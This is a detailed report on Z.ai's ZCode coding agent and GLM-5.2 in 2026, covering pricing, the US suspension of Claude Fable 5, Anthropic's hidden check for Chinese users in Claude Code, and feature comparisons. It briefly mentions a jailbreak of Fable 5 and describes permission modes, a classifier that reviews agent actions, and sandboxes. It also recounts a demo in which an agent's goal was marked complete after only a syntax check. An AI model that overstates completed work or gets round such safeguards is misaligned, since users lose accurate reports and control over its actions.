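The widest gap appeared outside programming, on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. Fable 5 cost $31 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $2.40. Tom's Hardware presented this as a thirteenfold difference in price, but Fable 5's work was also rated higher, at 1,587 to GLM-5.2's 1,266. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a gap that large means the stronger side should win about 86 percent of direct comparisons.

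### ZCode 3.0 and its own agent core

Until June, ZCode had been an interface for other companies' agents. *智谱发布ZCode 3.0* (2026), a short, machine-generated news item from DoNews, reported that version 3.0 switched to an agent core that Z.ai had written itself. Z.ai said it would stop maintaining the adapters for third-party agents and concentrate on its own. The release also added task workspaces that developers could group, a knowledge base about each project and a visual map of the branches in the project's version history.

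Developers who had used ZCode as a convenient front end for another agent lost a reason to keep it, but Z.ai gained control over every request from its subscribers' sessions. It could now decide what went into the prompt, when to compact the history and how to word the tool descriptions.

Developing a model and a harness together should bring gains. Each harness has its own format for tool calls and file edits, and a model trained on that format will make fewer malformed calls. Each malformed call leads to another request, in which the model re-reads the whole conversation. The harness maker can also write instructions to counter a model's known faults, such as the excessive checking in Snowflake's test, and can keep the start of each prompt identical so that the cache always matches. At Z.ai's prices, raising the cached share of input from 94 to 98 percent would cut the input bill by about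 14 percent.

The evidence that Z.ai had achieved such gains was thin. Its launch table for GLM-5.2 included no ZCode result. Three days after releasing its own agent, Z.ai instead advertised the model with a second Terminal-Bench score, 82.7 percent, labelled "Best Reported Harness". According to Hugging Face, that harness was Anthropic's Claude Code. Z.ai also removed the time limits for that run, which may account for part of the small improvement over 81.0 percent.

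In the same table, three models scored lower in their makers' own harnesses than in the neutral Terminus-2, according to Tabbit's reproduction of Z.ai's announcement, which lists the harness behind each score. Opus 4.8 got 78.9 percent in Claude Code, six points lower than in Terminus-2. GPT-5.5 scored less than a point lower in Codex, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored three points lower in Google's Gemini CLI. Time limits and other settings may have differed, so this doesn't prove that the companies' own harnesses are worse, but any advantage from tuning a model and harness together was too small to show up in these scores.

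Z.ai later reported that, with GLM-5.2 in both harnesses, ZCode's overall pass rate was 2.39 percent higher than Claude Code's, and 98 percent of ZCode's input came from the cache. A gain of that size is plausible, but it amounts to at most two or three extra tasks in a hundred, and Z.ai ran the test on its own product. A user on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, wrote that ZCode's tuning "understands the true upper bound of GLM-5.2 better than anything else", but no published measurement supports that claim. The better case for the switch was commercial, because Z.ai got a product whose costs it could control and whose users saw Z.ai's name.

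### Washington switches off Claude Fable 5

ZCode 3.0 and GLM-5.2 appeared the day after Anthropic withdrew its best models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version mostly reserved for vetted organisations, DW reported. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

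The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. According to the company, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and it had exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government did not publish its evidence.

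The restriction lasted 18 days. The government allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 in late June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision on X. Access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

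Z.ai can't have built its release in response to the order. The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 a.m. Beijing time on 13 June, and DoNews published its item on ZCode 3.0 at 11:04 p.m. the same day, less than 18 hours later. That is too little time to train a model of this size, write an agent core and open both to all subscribers. Z.ai could have brought a finished release forward by a few days or hours, but there is no evidence that it did.

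Z.ai published the weights on 16 June, while the industry was talking about the suspension, and promoted the licence with the words "no regional limits, technical access without borders". The terms were not new, since earlier GLM-5 models had carried the same MIT License, but the slogan was timely. Z.ai was less lucky with the timing of ZCode, which it launched worldwide on 1 July, the day Fable 5 came back.

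The suspension also removed less competition than some reports implied. The directive covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 remained on sale, and both ranked above GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis' index. Tom's Hardware wrote that GLM-5.2 was now the most capable model that many users outside the United States could legally access, but that holds at most for places such as China, where Anthropic didn't sell its models anyway. The episode did give Z.ai an argument for open weights, because no government can switch off a model that a company has already downloaded and runs on its own machines.

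### A "DeepSeek moment"

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek startled Silicon Valley with a powerful, cheap model. Some American developers now called GLM-5.2 a new "DeepSeek moment", according to *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026). Matt Velloso, a former vice-president at Meta and Google DeepMind, used GLM-5.2 "all day" and called it the first open model good enough to be a "daily driver". He also found it terser than GPT-5.5. That is a little surprising, given how many tokens GLM-5.2 spends on reasoning.

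Shen reported that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index among the models then available, which excluded Fable 5 because Anthropic had just withdrawn it. On Code Arena, a site where people vote on web pages built by competing models, GLM-5.2 ranked second, behind Fable 5 and ahead of every version of Opus 4 and GPT-5.5, even though it couldn't see the pages it was designing. In Willison's informal test of drawing animals in code, it produced an excellent pelican on a bicycle, but its opossum on a scooter was much worse than GLM-5.1's.

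Because GLM-5.2's weights were open, Z.ai had to share demand for the model with other providers. The day after the weights came out, Willison counted nine providers of GLM-5.2 on the OpenRouter marketplace, almost all charging the same prices as Z.ai. Z.ai's shares still rose by as much as 42 percent during the day on 22 June, taking its market value past HK$1 trillion, or about $128 billion. That was roughly a thousand times its cloud business's revenue in the first half of the year.

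## July 2026: the free launch and its purpose

Z.ai launched ZCode on Wednesday, 1 July 2026, though little of the software was new. The company had released the first Z Code in December and a version with its own agent on 13 June. In July it added free GLM use for newcomers and a bonus for existing subscribers, and it promoted ZCode abroad, including through a listing on Product Hunt.

### What was free, and for how long

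The app was free to download from Z.ai's launch page, *ZCode*, for macOS and Windows, with a beta for Linux. Z.ai offered free use of its models for only a few days, but the app was still free to download when Amplifying checked on 13 November.

Reports disagree about how much it gave away. Shen wrote that new users received five million free tokens, which suggests a one-time grant. The Decoder reported up to five million tokens a day for five days. Bitdoze's *Zcode Review* (2026), which carries referral links to Z.ai's subscription, also describes a daily allowance, split into three million tokens for GLM-5.2 and two million for GLM-5-Turbo. MindStudio later described the standard trial as several million tokens per day for a set number of days. The daily version is almost certainly right, and Shen's figure is probably one day's allowance. A newcomer who used everything over the five days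 would therefore get 25 million tokens, 15 million of them for GLM-5.2.

The GLM-5.2 allowance covers about one average agent task a day, based on the figure of 2.69 million tokens per task from the compression experiments described earlier. It goes much further on small jobs. The demonstration on Z.ai's launch page, a browser version of the board game Gomoku, shows a count of 89,000 tokens, so a day's allowance would cover more than thirty of those. With the usual share of cached input, the 15 million GLM-5.2 tokens would cost about $5 at list prices. Z.ai could afford that even while it was short of chips, but five tasks give a user little basis for judging how well an agent works on a large codebase.

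Subscribers to the GLM Coding Plan got about 1.5 times their usual quota until 31 July, but only for work they did in ZCode. Z.ai left the size of the allowance alone and instead charged less of it for each use. Normally GLM-5.2 used up quota at three times the basic rate during peak hours and at the basic rate otherwise, according to Z.ai's *Plan Update Announcement* (2026). Bitdoze gives the July rates in ZCode as 2 and 0.67. For a Lite subscriber, whose weekly limit was about 400 prompts, the difference looked like this:

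| When the subscriber used GLM-5.2 | Prompts per week in other tools | Prompts per week in ZCode |
|---|---|---|
| Off-peak only | about 400 | about 600 |
| Peak hours only | about 130 | about 200 |

A prompt here is one request from the developer, and Z.ai estimated that each would trigger 15 to 20 model calls. Peak hours ran from 14:00 to 18:00 Singapore time, Monday to Friday. Those hours fall in the middle of the night in New York but cover the whole morning in Berlin, so European subscribers had more reason to plan around them.

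ZCode's better use of the cache might save Z.ai about 14 percent of the input bill, but the bonus cut the quota charge by a third, so caching can't explain the whole discount. Most of the discount was a promotion, for which Z.ai supplied the extra computing time.

The launch page listed Lite at $16.20 a month, Pro at $64.80 and Max at $144, next to higher prices of $18, $72 and $160. Pro came with five times Lite's usage and Max with twenty times. The lower prices were probably a 10 percent discount for paying for three months at once, unrelated to the launch. TechRounder had already found the $16.20 rate for Lite on a quarterly plan, and Amplifying's *ZCode* recorded on 3 July that Max cost $160 a month or $1,344 a year.

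Z.ai said that its plans cost significantly less than comparable ones from Anthropic and Cursor, according to Techzine. HyScaler's *GLM's Coding Plan* found that Z.ai's Pro and Max plans cost more by list price alone. Both can be true, because plans with similar names allow very different amounts of use.

Z.ai had been rationing new subscriptions since January and didn't open general sales until the end of July, when the bonus was about to expire. During the launch month, someone who liked the trial might have had to compete for the limited number of subscriptions sold each day, so the offer was better suited to moving existing subscribers into ZCode than to winning new ones.

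Developers who used their own API key avoided the queue. Bitdoze says ZCode accepted keys from providers including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot and the marketplace OpenRouter, and worked with any service that used OpenAI's or Anthropic's format. That included models on the developer's own computer, whose only running cost was electricity. Z.ai earned nothing from these users, but it didn't need its own chips to serve them.

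### Why give the harness away

Z.ai hasn't publicly explained why ZCode is free, so any explanation has to be inferred from the terms of the offer. Zixuan Li, the company's head of global operations, wrote on X on 2 July that "competition and collaboration are what push all of us forward". Li added that Z.ai had built ZCode by "standing on the shoulders of an incredible open developer community", Shen reported. On the launch page, Z.ai promotes its subscription with the line "GLM is tuned for ZCode" and promises faster and steadier work.

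Z.ai probably gives ZCode away to sell more GLM subscriptions. The app runs on the developer's computer, so another copy costs Z.ai almost nothing, while every GLM request occupies a chip. Z.ai also can't sell GLM to a developer who has no harness to run it in. A free harness could get more developers to try GLM, better terms inside ZCode could persuade them to use it regularly, and habit and stored settings could then keep them from leaving. If that happens, Z.ai can earn back the cost of the app through subscriptions.

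The free app made GLM easier to try. In the spring, a developer had to hear about GLM, buy a key and change the settings of another company's tool. With ZCode, the same person could install one program, sign in and give GLM a task before paying anything. Claude Code users could also reuse some of their existing work. Many of them keep their project's rules in a file called CLAUDE.md, and when they set up ZCode, it copied that file's contents into its own file, AGENTS.md. According to Bitdoze, ZCode could also install plugins from Claude Code's marketplace.

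ZCode mostly saved developers effort rather than money, because they could already run GLM in Claude Code without paying Anthropic. Coding tools were also commonly free to start using. By Techzine's count, only 4.7 million of GitHub Copilot's roughly 20 million users paid for it. Z.ai, which many Western developers hardly knew, could not easily have charged for a new agent, and making ZCode free removed an objection to it without giving developers a reason to prefer it.

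The better terms were supposed to supply that reason, but they appealed mainly to people who had already chosen GLM. Someone with a Claude subscription gained nothing from a bonus on GLM quota. The bonus encouraged GLM subscribers to use ZCode instead of other harnesses, but it didn't give developers a reason to choose GLM over other models. It still helped Z.ai, which had more control over its costs when subscribers used its own harness.

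Z.ai kept using prices this way after July. In September its *GLM-5.3-Flash Usage Campaign* gave paying subscribers unlimited use of a smaller model in ZCode every night from 23:00 to 09:00 Singapore time, but only double the usual quota in other supported tools. Z.ai later extended the campaign from 20 September to 7 October, according to *Overview*, its guide to the plan. Those hours are night in China and 11 a.m. to 9 p.m. in New York, so Z.ai was probably giving away chip time that would otherwise have gone unused.

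Z.ai's *Usage Policy* restricts the plan to tools that the company supports, and accounts with more than three violations may lose access. Z.ai could have gone much further than the bonus by removing Claude Code from the supported tools, forcing subscribers to choose between it and the plan. Instead, the launch page advertised support for more than 20 coding tools. This was probably wise, because many subscribers had bought the plan to use in a tool they already liked, and some would have cancelled. With the bonus, a subscriber who stayed in Claude Code during July got a third less usage than in ZCode but could otherwise carry on as before.

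The argument is weakest on keeping users. Any other agent can read the project rules in AGENTS.md, which are plain text. Other agents can also read "skills", written instructions for recurring jobs, which ZCode kept in folders named ".claude", where Claude Code also looks for them. After setup, ZCode read only AGENTS.md, so a developer who returned to Claude Code had the minor task of copying any new rules back. Conversation histories, saved checkpoints and connections to the messaging apps WeChat and Feishu were harder to move. These are useful, but hardly enough to keep a developer who has found a better model.

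Bring-your-own-key (BYOK) support and open weights let a developer stop paying Z.ai without giving up ZCode or GLM. Cloudflare and other companies sold access to GLM-5.2, and a developer could connect ZCode to OpenRouter and choose one of the hosts that offered the model there.

Z.ai presumably accepted this because an app tied to a single Chinese model would have put off the developers it wanted to reach. Heavy users also had a financial reason to keep the subscription. Z.ai estimated that a full month's quota would cost 15 to 30 times the subscription fee at its per-token prices, or $270 to $540 for the $18 Lite plan. Even a subscriber who used a tenth of the quota would have paid more by the token, and most other hosts of GLM-5.2 charged about the same per-token rates as Z.ai.

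So the cheap subscription was a much stronger reason to stay than anything stored in the app. But it was expensive to provide, and Z.ai had already raised prices and cut allowances in the spring when it ran short of chips. Subscribers who had come for the low price could leave if it rose, and the free harness would do little to keep them.

### Hidden code in Claude Code

On 30 June, the day before the launch, an X account called International Cyber Digest accused Anthropic of hiding "spyware-like code" in Claude Code to target Chinese users, in a post that it-daily reproduced. A Reddit user named LegitMichel777 had made the discovery. According to KOCPC's *Claude Code Found to Have Hidden Chinese User Detection Mechanism*, the user had noticed that version 2.1.196 of Claude Code switched off its remote-control feature whenever a proxy (a server that relays requests) was in use. LegitMichel777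 took the program apart to learn why and found a check that Anthropic had never mentioned. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) reports that an independent developer known as Thereallo found the same check in that version.

The check ran only for people who used a proxy. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that Claude Code checked whether the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, and whether the proxy's address contained a Chinese domain or the name of a Chinese AI lab. It recorded the result in the standing instructions that it sends with every request. In the line beginning "Today's date is", it changed the date format and replaced the apostrophe with a nearly identical character. This is a form of steganography, because Anthropic's servers could read the result but a person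 reading the prompt would see an ordinary date.

Putting the signal in the prompt was clever because a reseller has to forward the prompt for the model to do the work. When a reseller passes on requests from many customers, Anthropic sees the reseller's account and server, not the customers' computers.

Anthropic also disguised the code with a simple XOR cipher, which combines each character with the number 91. It turns ".cn", the ending of Chinese web addresses, into "u85", and applying it again restores the original. This hides the text from a simple search of the program, but not from someone who examines how the program works. Anthropic added the check in version 2.1.91, released on 2 April, and did not mention it in the release notes.

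Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, called the check "an experiment we launched in March" to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation by competing labs. Shihipar said that the team had since introduced stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the check for a while, and that the next day's release would take it out completely. The code was already in the April release, so the US government's order of 12 June can't have prompted it, although Malwarebytes suggested that it might have.

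Anthropic had a problem with resellers in China. They sold Claude subscriptions that cost $100 in the United States for about $12, it-daily wrote, citing The Washington Post. Engineers at several Chinese technology companies said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code, according to WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. Anthropic had also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Alibaba of using Claude's output without permission to train their own models.

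The hidden signal revealed only whether the time zone and the proxy's address matched Anthropic's lists. The reports don't describe it as carrying the user's code or files. LegitMichel777 still called it "a fundamental violation of user trust", because a program that can read every file and run commands could send far more by the same route. Skilled attackers could also easily get around the check, according to the Reddit post. If so, it was most likely to catch people who weren't hiding, perhaps including a traveller whose laptop was set to Shanghai time. Anthropic could reply that the check would have caught nobody if it had been announced, but that doesn't answer the complaint that the company put a covert channel into a tool to which developers had given access to their machines. By 7 July Anthropic had not published a detailed account, so it is unclear what it did with the users it flagged.

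Developers who ran GLM inside Claude Code may also have triggered the check, since they had replaced Anthropic's server address with Z.ai's. In that case, the prompt containing the altered date went to Z.ai instead of Anthropic.

There is no sign that Z.ai timed its launch to coincide with the scandal. It had released ZCode 3.0 more than two weeks earlier, and the launch page uses a preview image labelled 20260628 (28 June), two days before the post on X. Shen's article of 2 July did report both the launch and Anthropic's removal of the code in its opening sentence, but Li does not mention Anthropic or the hidden check in the remarks quoted there.

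The episode probably helped Z.ai most in China, where it could sell openly to developers who had been using Claude against Anthropic's rules. Malwarebytes reported that Alibaba banned Claude Code over the affair, though there is no evidence that Alibaba's engineers moved to ZCode. Developers elsewhere who worried about hidden code had little reason to trust ZCode more than Claude Code. Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.2 but not the app's source code, so developers would also have had to reverse-engineer ZCode to find out what it was sending.

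## How ZCode works and how its rivals differ

ZCode's single window contains a chat with the agent, a file list, a terminal, a web browser and a panel for Git, the program most developers use to record the versions of a project. ZCode has no conventional code editor, as the developer Flavio Copes points out in *A deep dive into ZCode* (2026). The user describes a job in the chat, the agent does it, and the user reviews the result.

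### A game of Gomoku

A demonstration on Z.ai's launch page, *ZCode*, shows one task from start to finish. The user asks for a Gomoku game against a computer opponent, in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. The window shows GLM-5.2 set to Max effort and the permission setting "Ask before changes".

The agent first looks for existing code, but it fails to list the folder, and a Git command returns an error because the folder isn't a Git repository. The agent decides there is nothing to extend and writes three files: a web page, a style sheet and a 471-line JavaScript program. The program's computer opponent scores possible moves near the stones already on the board for attack and defence, prefers the centre and plays the highest-scoring move, all without using a language model.

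Next the agent runs `node --check`, which checks a JavaScript file for syntax errors without running it, and finds none. It then removes a font that the page would have loaded from the internet, so that the game also works offline. After about three minutes and 89,000 tokens, it has added 734 lines and removed seven.

ZCode marks the goal "Complete", with all five steps done, but this means only that the agent wrote code for every step and that one of the three files passed a syntax check. The agent reported that it never opened the game in a browser and left that to the developer. The syntax check didn't cover the web page or the style sheet, and it would catch a missing bracket but not a game that declares the wrong winner or ignores clicks. One of the completed steps was to adapt the board to phone screens, which the developer can confirm only by looking at it.

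Z.ai also seems to have edited the demonstration. A line in the terminal output is dated 19 April 2026, eight weeks before GLM-5.2 came out, and the side panel shows a Git branch for a folder that had no repository a few minutes earlier. Z.ai may have used an early version of the model or combined several runs into one picture. The steps follow the order reviewers describe, but the time and token count are weak evidence of how ZCode performs.

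### Goals that run unattended

An ordinary session ends with the first answer that contains no tool call, so the model can stop too early, and the developer then has to type "continue". Goal Mode adds a second loop around the first. The developer types `/goal` and an objective, and whenever the model stops, ZCode checks whether the model has reached the objective. If it hasn't, ZCode starts another round.

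*ZCode AI Review 2026* (Dragos, 2026), the November version of the Bitdoze review, reports that ZCode checks whether a goal is complete by looking at changed files, command output and test results, and doesn't count a plan or a long working time as evidence. One unfinished item on the to-do list blocks completion. Each session can have one goal, which the developer can pause, resume, replace or clear, and which remains after the app is closed. mcp.directory's *ZCode vs Claude Code* reports that Z.ai calls the check "failed-closed", meaning that the work continues unless the check succeeds.

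This works better when the objective has a definite test. Copes gives "make the test suite pass" as an example of a good goal and "make the app better" as an example of a bad one. The Gomoku request includes no way to test the game, though it sounds precise. A developer could have added "play a full game in the browser and confirm that the right side wins".

Claude Code and Codex also have a `/goal` command, and both had it before ZCode's worldwide launch. Anthropic added it to Claude Code in version 2.1.139, in May 2026. Codex's version was still experimental that month and users had to switch it on, according to *Codex /goal vs Claude Code /goal* (2026). It later worked in Codex's desktop app, terminal program and editor extension, according to watermelonwater.tech's *Codex 重磅更新全解读*. So mcp.directory was wrong to write in July that Claude Code had no direct equivalent. In November, Dragos's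 comparison table still listed the function as missing from Claude Code, although Dragos wrote that the table had been rechecked against official documentation.

The three products differ in how they decide that a goal is complete. In Claude Code, a separate model evaluates the condition after each turn. That model can't use tools, according to BestHub's *Master Claude Code's New Features*, so it can only evaluate what Claude has written in the conversation. If Claude doesn't print the test results, the model has no way to check whether the tests passed. ZCode's check uses files and command output, which sounds stricter, but ZCode still accepted a syntax check as sufficient evidence that a game was complete. OpenAI leaves more of the work to the developer. Its guide to Codex recommends naming one objective and one stopping condition, and specifying the commands or files that will prove progress,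 which is good advice for ZCode users too.

An unattended agent also needs rules for when to stop. According to Anthropic, Claude Code clears the goal after an error that only the user can fix, such as a failed login, an empty credit balance or a model that is no longer available, but keeps it after other errors. ZCode added a similar safeguard on 3 November in version 3.17.2, which ends repeated runs that make no progress, according to Releasebot's *ZCode Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The same version automatically resumes scripted jobs when a subscriber's used-up quota resets. Without limits on stalled runs, a long run can use much of a user's quota. One ZCode user quoted by mcp.directory reported that a single task had used about 55 million tokens, or 27 percent of a week's quota.

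On 11 August Z.ai announced the official launch of goals, subagents, remote control and idle-time tasks, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Reviewers had already described goals and remote control in early July.

### Subagents and scripted workflows

A subagent is a second agent loop with its own conversation. The main agent gives it a job, such as finding every place where a program calculates tax, and receives only the result. Subagents save time when several work in parallel, and they save tokens by keeping the main conversation shorter. If a subagent reads 50,000 tokens of code and returns a 500-token answer, the main conversation grows by only 500 tokens.

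Copes, who tested ZCode some time after 28 August, could not define specialised subagents in it, though Claude Code allowed this. Z.ai caught up quickly. Version 3.14.0, released on 19 September, added "dynamic workflows", in which a script starts several subagents and coordinates their work. From 12 October developers could choose a different model for each subagent in a workflow and save a run to replay later. By version 4.1.2, of 1 December, ZCode also chose some subagents' models itself. If the main agent uses GLM-5.4, Z.ai's newest model, the built-in subagents use the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash unless the developer changes the setting.

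Claude Code has both functions, and BestHub also calls the second one dynamic workflows. Claude Code's subagents can start further subagents several levels deep, according to mcp.directory. Anthropic says the `claude agents` command opens a screen that lists every session and shows whether it is running, has finished or needs an answer from the developer. Google's Antigravity launched in November 2025 with a similar window for managing agents.

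Agents that work in the same folder can overwrite each other's changes. The usual solution is a worktree, a second working copy of a Git repository in a separate folder. ZCode added worktrees on 13 November and extended them to projects on remote machines on 1 December. Codex's desktop app has them too.

Cursor can go further and give each agent its own computer in the cloud. According to AI/TLDR (2026), Cursor installs a project's software on a schedule and saves the state of the machine, and each new agent starts from a copy. If an installation fails, Cursor keeps using the last working version. By Cursor's own measurement, agents that start this way produce their first output three times sooner. GitHub Copilot also has a cloud agent, which can take a bug report on GitHub and return a proposed change.

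Cloud agents keep working when the user closes the laptop, but an ordinary ZCode session stops. A user who has a server can avoid this. According to one developer's notes on *ZCode*, it can run projects in Docker containers or on other machines through SSH, a standard way to log in to a remote computer. Since 20 October, these sessions have continued after the user's own computer disconnects.

### Permissions and sandboxes

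When Copes asked ZCode to suggest improvements to a blog post, the agent stopped before its first shell command and asked for approval. Copes could allow the command once, allow all commands of that pattern in the project, or refuse. How often ZCode asks depends on its permission mode, which the developer changes with Shift+Tab. Bitdoze listed five modes in July:

- Default Mode asks about some actions.
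- Confirm Before Changes asks about every edit and command.
- Auto Edit changes files freely but asks before running commands.
- Plan Mode presents a plan and waits for approval.
- Full Access rarely asks.

Copes found only four, without Default Mode, so Z.ai may have simplified the menu in between. Dragos still listed five in November.

Until version 3.17.2, high-risk operations could go ahead in Plan Mode, and subagents were less restricted than the main session. Z.ai fixed both problems on 3 November. In October it had already changed "Autonomous Mode" to require confirmation for dangerous commands. Other changes made approval prompts easier to turn off. The approval window has included a button for full access since September, and ZCode has been able to remember that choice since November.

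Claude Code uses the same key to change modes, and its Manual mode also asks before most edits and commands. It also has an auto mode, which reviewers don't describe in ZCode. In this mode, a second model called the classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the developer, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. This avoids both constant questions and unrestricted access, though the classifier can be wrong.

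No permission system can fully predict what a command will do. If a developer allows the agent to run the project's tests, for example, those tests may include code that the agent wrote a minute earlier, and that code can do anything the developer's account can do. A sandbox reduces this risk because the operating system limits which folders a command can change and whether it can use the network. Codex runs commands in a sandbox with several levels of access. ZCode sandboxes workflow scripts, but reviewers don't mention a sandbox for ordinary shell commands. Its users therefore depend more on reading each request before they approve it, which works badly when the agent is supposed to work on a goal overnight.

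The products are more alike in everyday use. At launch, ZCode asked for approval by default before running sensitive commands, "just like with competing solutions", according to Techzine.

### Undoing the agent's work

ZCode saves a checkpoint with every message. The developer can review all the changes that followed a message, undo only the latest ones or return the files to an earlier state. This helps even Git users, because an agent may edit dozens of files before the developer commits a version. The Gomoku folder had no repository, so checkpoints would have been the only way to restore earlier versions of its files.

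A checkpoint restores only files. If the agent has deleted records from a live database or sent an email, going back to an earlier message won't undo that.

Dragos's table wrongly lists Claude Code and Cursor as lacking checkpoints. Claude Code gained a `/rewind` command in September 2025, and Cursor's users could restore earlier checkpoints before that. The table also lists Claude Code as having no plugin marketplace, but Dragos writes in the same article that ZCode can install plugins from "the Claude Code plugin marketplace".

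### Skills, plugins and a look at the browser

Besides the skills it can share with Claude Code, ZCode supports plugins and the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format for connecting an agent to outside tools, such as a company's database. Plugins bundle skills, MCP connections and other additions, including hooks. Hooks are commands that run automatically at certain moments, such as after every edit.

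All of this came from Claude Code or already existed there, which made it easy for Z.ai to offer a large selection from the start. In July Composio's *ZCode vs Claude Code* (2026) still rated Claude Code higher for extensions, citing its hooks, marketplace and Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other programs on top of the agent. Z.ai has since added plugins with their own visual interfaces, a plugin that publishes a website with one click, and several for documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Since 23 November the store has shown different plugins depending on the user's account region.

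Every tool also uses tokens, because its description is part of the opening prompt. In the earlier example of a fifty-request session, 5,000 tokens of extra tool descriptions would add 250,000 tokens to the total. On 20 October ZCode added a search function that loads tool descriptions only when the agent needs them.

The browser changed more than any other part of ZCode, which matters for demonstrations like the Gomoku game. In July, ZCode could show the developer a web page, but because GLM-5.2 reads only text, the agent needed an MCP service called Visual Understanding to examine a screenshot. GLM-5.3-Flash, released in late August, accepts images, and ZCode began to use it for visual work. The Browser Use plugin, on by default by November, lets the agent open pages, click, fill in forms and take screenshots. GLM-5.4 brought image input to the main model on 23 November. Version 4.1.2 of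 ZCode can control the developer's own Chrome or Edge.

The agent could now test its Gomoku game by playing it, but it might not. In version 4.0.0, which introduced GLM-5.4, Z.ai removed an extra visual check from its document, spreadsheet and presentation plugins. Z.ai didn't explain why in the release notes. Perhaps the new model made the check unnecessary, or the check was too slow.

Several rivals also let agents use a browser. Codex and Claude Code both have Chrome extensions, and browser control was one of Antigravity's main attractions when Google launched it.

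### From a phone, in a chat app, or overnight

ZCode offers two ways to follow a task from elsewhere. With Remote Control, the developer scans a QR code and sees the desktop session on a phone. The computer does all the work and has to stay on. Since 20 October, developers have also been able to connect the phone by logging in with an account, which Z.ai describes as more secure.

The second way, Bot Channel, connects ZCode to a messaging app. The developer can ask a bot how a task is going, start another one or change the model. Z.ai's launch page and Copes both list WeChat, Feishu and Telegram. Dragos names only WeChat and Feishu, so Telegram may not be available to everyone. Feishu is a workplace app from ByteDance, and since October a whole team can use the bot in a Feishu group. The model's provider receives the code it needs for the task, and whatever the bot quotes in a reply passes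 through the messaging company's servers. Copes's assurance that the code stays on the developer's machine is therefore only partly true.

Claude Code has had its own Remote Control, which also uses a QR code, since 25 February 2026, months before ZCode's launch. It also supports chat through Telegram and Discord, according to mcp.directory. Codex users can follow cloud tasks in the ChatGPT phone app, and Cursor has let developers start agents from a phone's browser since 2025. Dragos's table, however, lists both Claude Code and Cursor as lacking phone control.

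ZCode's choice of chat apps is unusual. Techzine pointed out that WeChat, Feishu and Telegram dominate professional communication among Chinese developers. Most American developers, however, have little use for a Feishu bot. Z.ai has promised Discord support but had not delivered it by early November.

ZCode can also run tasks on a schedule, with templates that include a summary for the weekday team meeting and a daily scan for risks. Codex has automations too. ZCode's idle-time tasks are more original. The developer queues a job, and Z.ai runs it when it has spare computing power, without counting it against the subscriber's quota. Like the free nights in September, these tasks probably cost the company little. In November Z.ai was still rolling them out to subscribers, who can run only a limited number.

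### Models, and the form of the tool

After the launch, Z.ai added ready-made settings for more models from other companies, including Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot and models from Xiaomi. A GLM subagent can work alongside Claude or DeepSeek subagents in the same session. Mixing models this way doesn't waste the cache, because each subagent has its own conversation anyway.

mcp.directory calls this mixing of vendors ZCode's "real differentiator". That is fair compared with Claude Code and Codex, which use their makers' own models unless the user changes the settings. The claim is much weaker against Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which sell models from several companies in one subscription.

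ZCode is mainly a desktop app, whereas Claude Code also runs in a terminal, a code editor or a browser. Codex comes in the same four forms, and watermelonwater.tech considers its desktop app the most complete. i-SCOOP's *ZCode by Z.ai brings agent-first coding to a market* reports that Google relaunched Antigravity as version 2.0 in May 2026.

A terminal version matters most for automation. A company may want an agent to examine every proposed code change on a server, without a screen or a person to operate it. In July, Composio counted this "headless" use among Claude Code's advantages. By November, Amplifying's page on *ZCode* listed a headless command line inside the app. The page still called ZCode proprietary, although Z.ai had released the source code in September, according to TechNode's *Zhipu open-sources ZCode after data dispute and plans no-retention controls for MaaS* (2026).

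Codex's desktop app, like ZCode, runs several tasks side by side and shows their Git changes, and Claude Code has a screen for managing sessions. Tech Growth's *What Is ZCode?* proposes a deeper difference, that Claude Code and Codex are agents while ZCode is a control console for agents, but these features mean that distinction no longer holds.

### The functions that set ZCode apart

Few of ZCode's functions are unique. The clearest exceptions are control through WeChat and Feishu, which matters mostly in China, and free idle-time tasks, which require a Z.ai subscription. Goal Mode, which mcp.directory called ZCode's headline feature, is not unique. ZCode makes it easier than Claude Code and Codex do to mix models from different companies, but some other rivals also make this easy.

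| Function | ZCode, July 2026 | ZCode 4.1.2, December 2026 | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Desktop app | Desktop app with headless command line | Terminal, editor, desktop, browser | Terminal, editor, desktop, browser |
| Goals | Yes | Yes, with a stop when progress ends | Yes, since May | Yes, experimental in May |
| Subagents | Yes, officially from August | Yes, with scripted workflows | Yes, with scripted workflows | Yes |
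| Limits on actions | Permission modes | Permission modes; sandbox for workflow scripts | Permission modes or a reviewing model | Permission modes and a sandbox |
| Browser | Preview for the developer | Agent controls built-in browser, Chrome or Edge | Chrome extension | Chrome extension |
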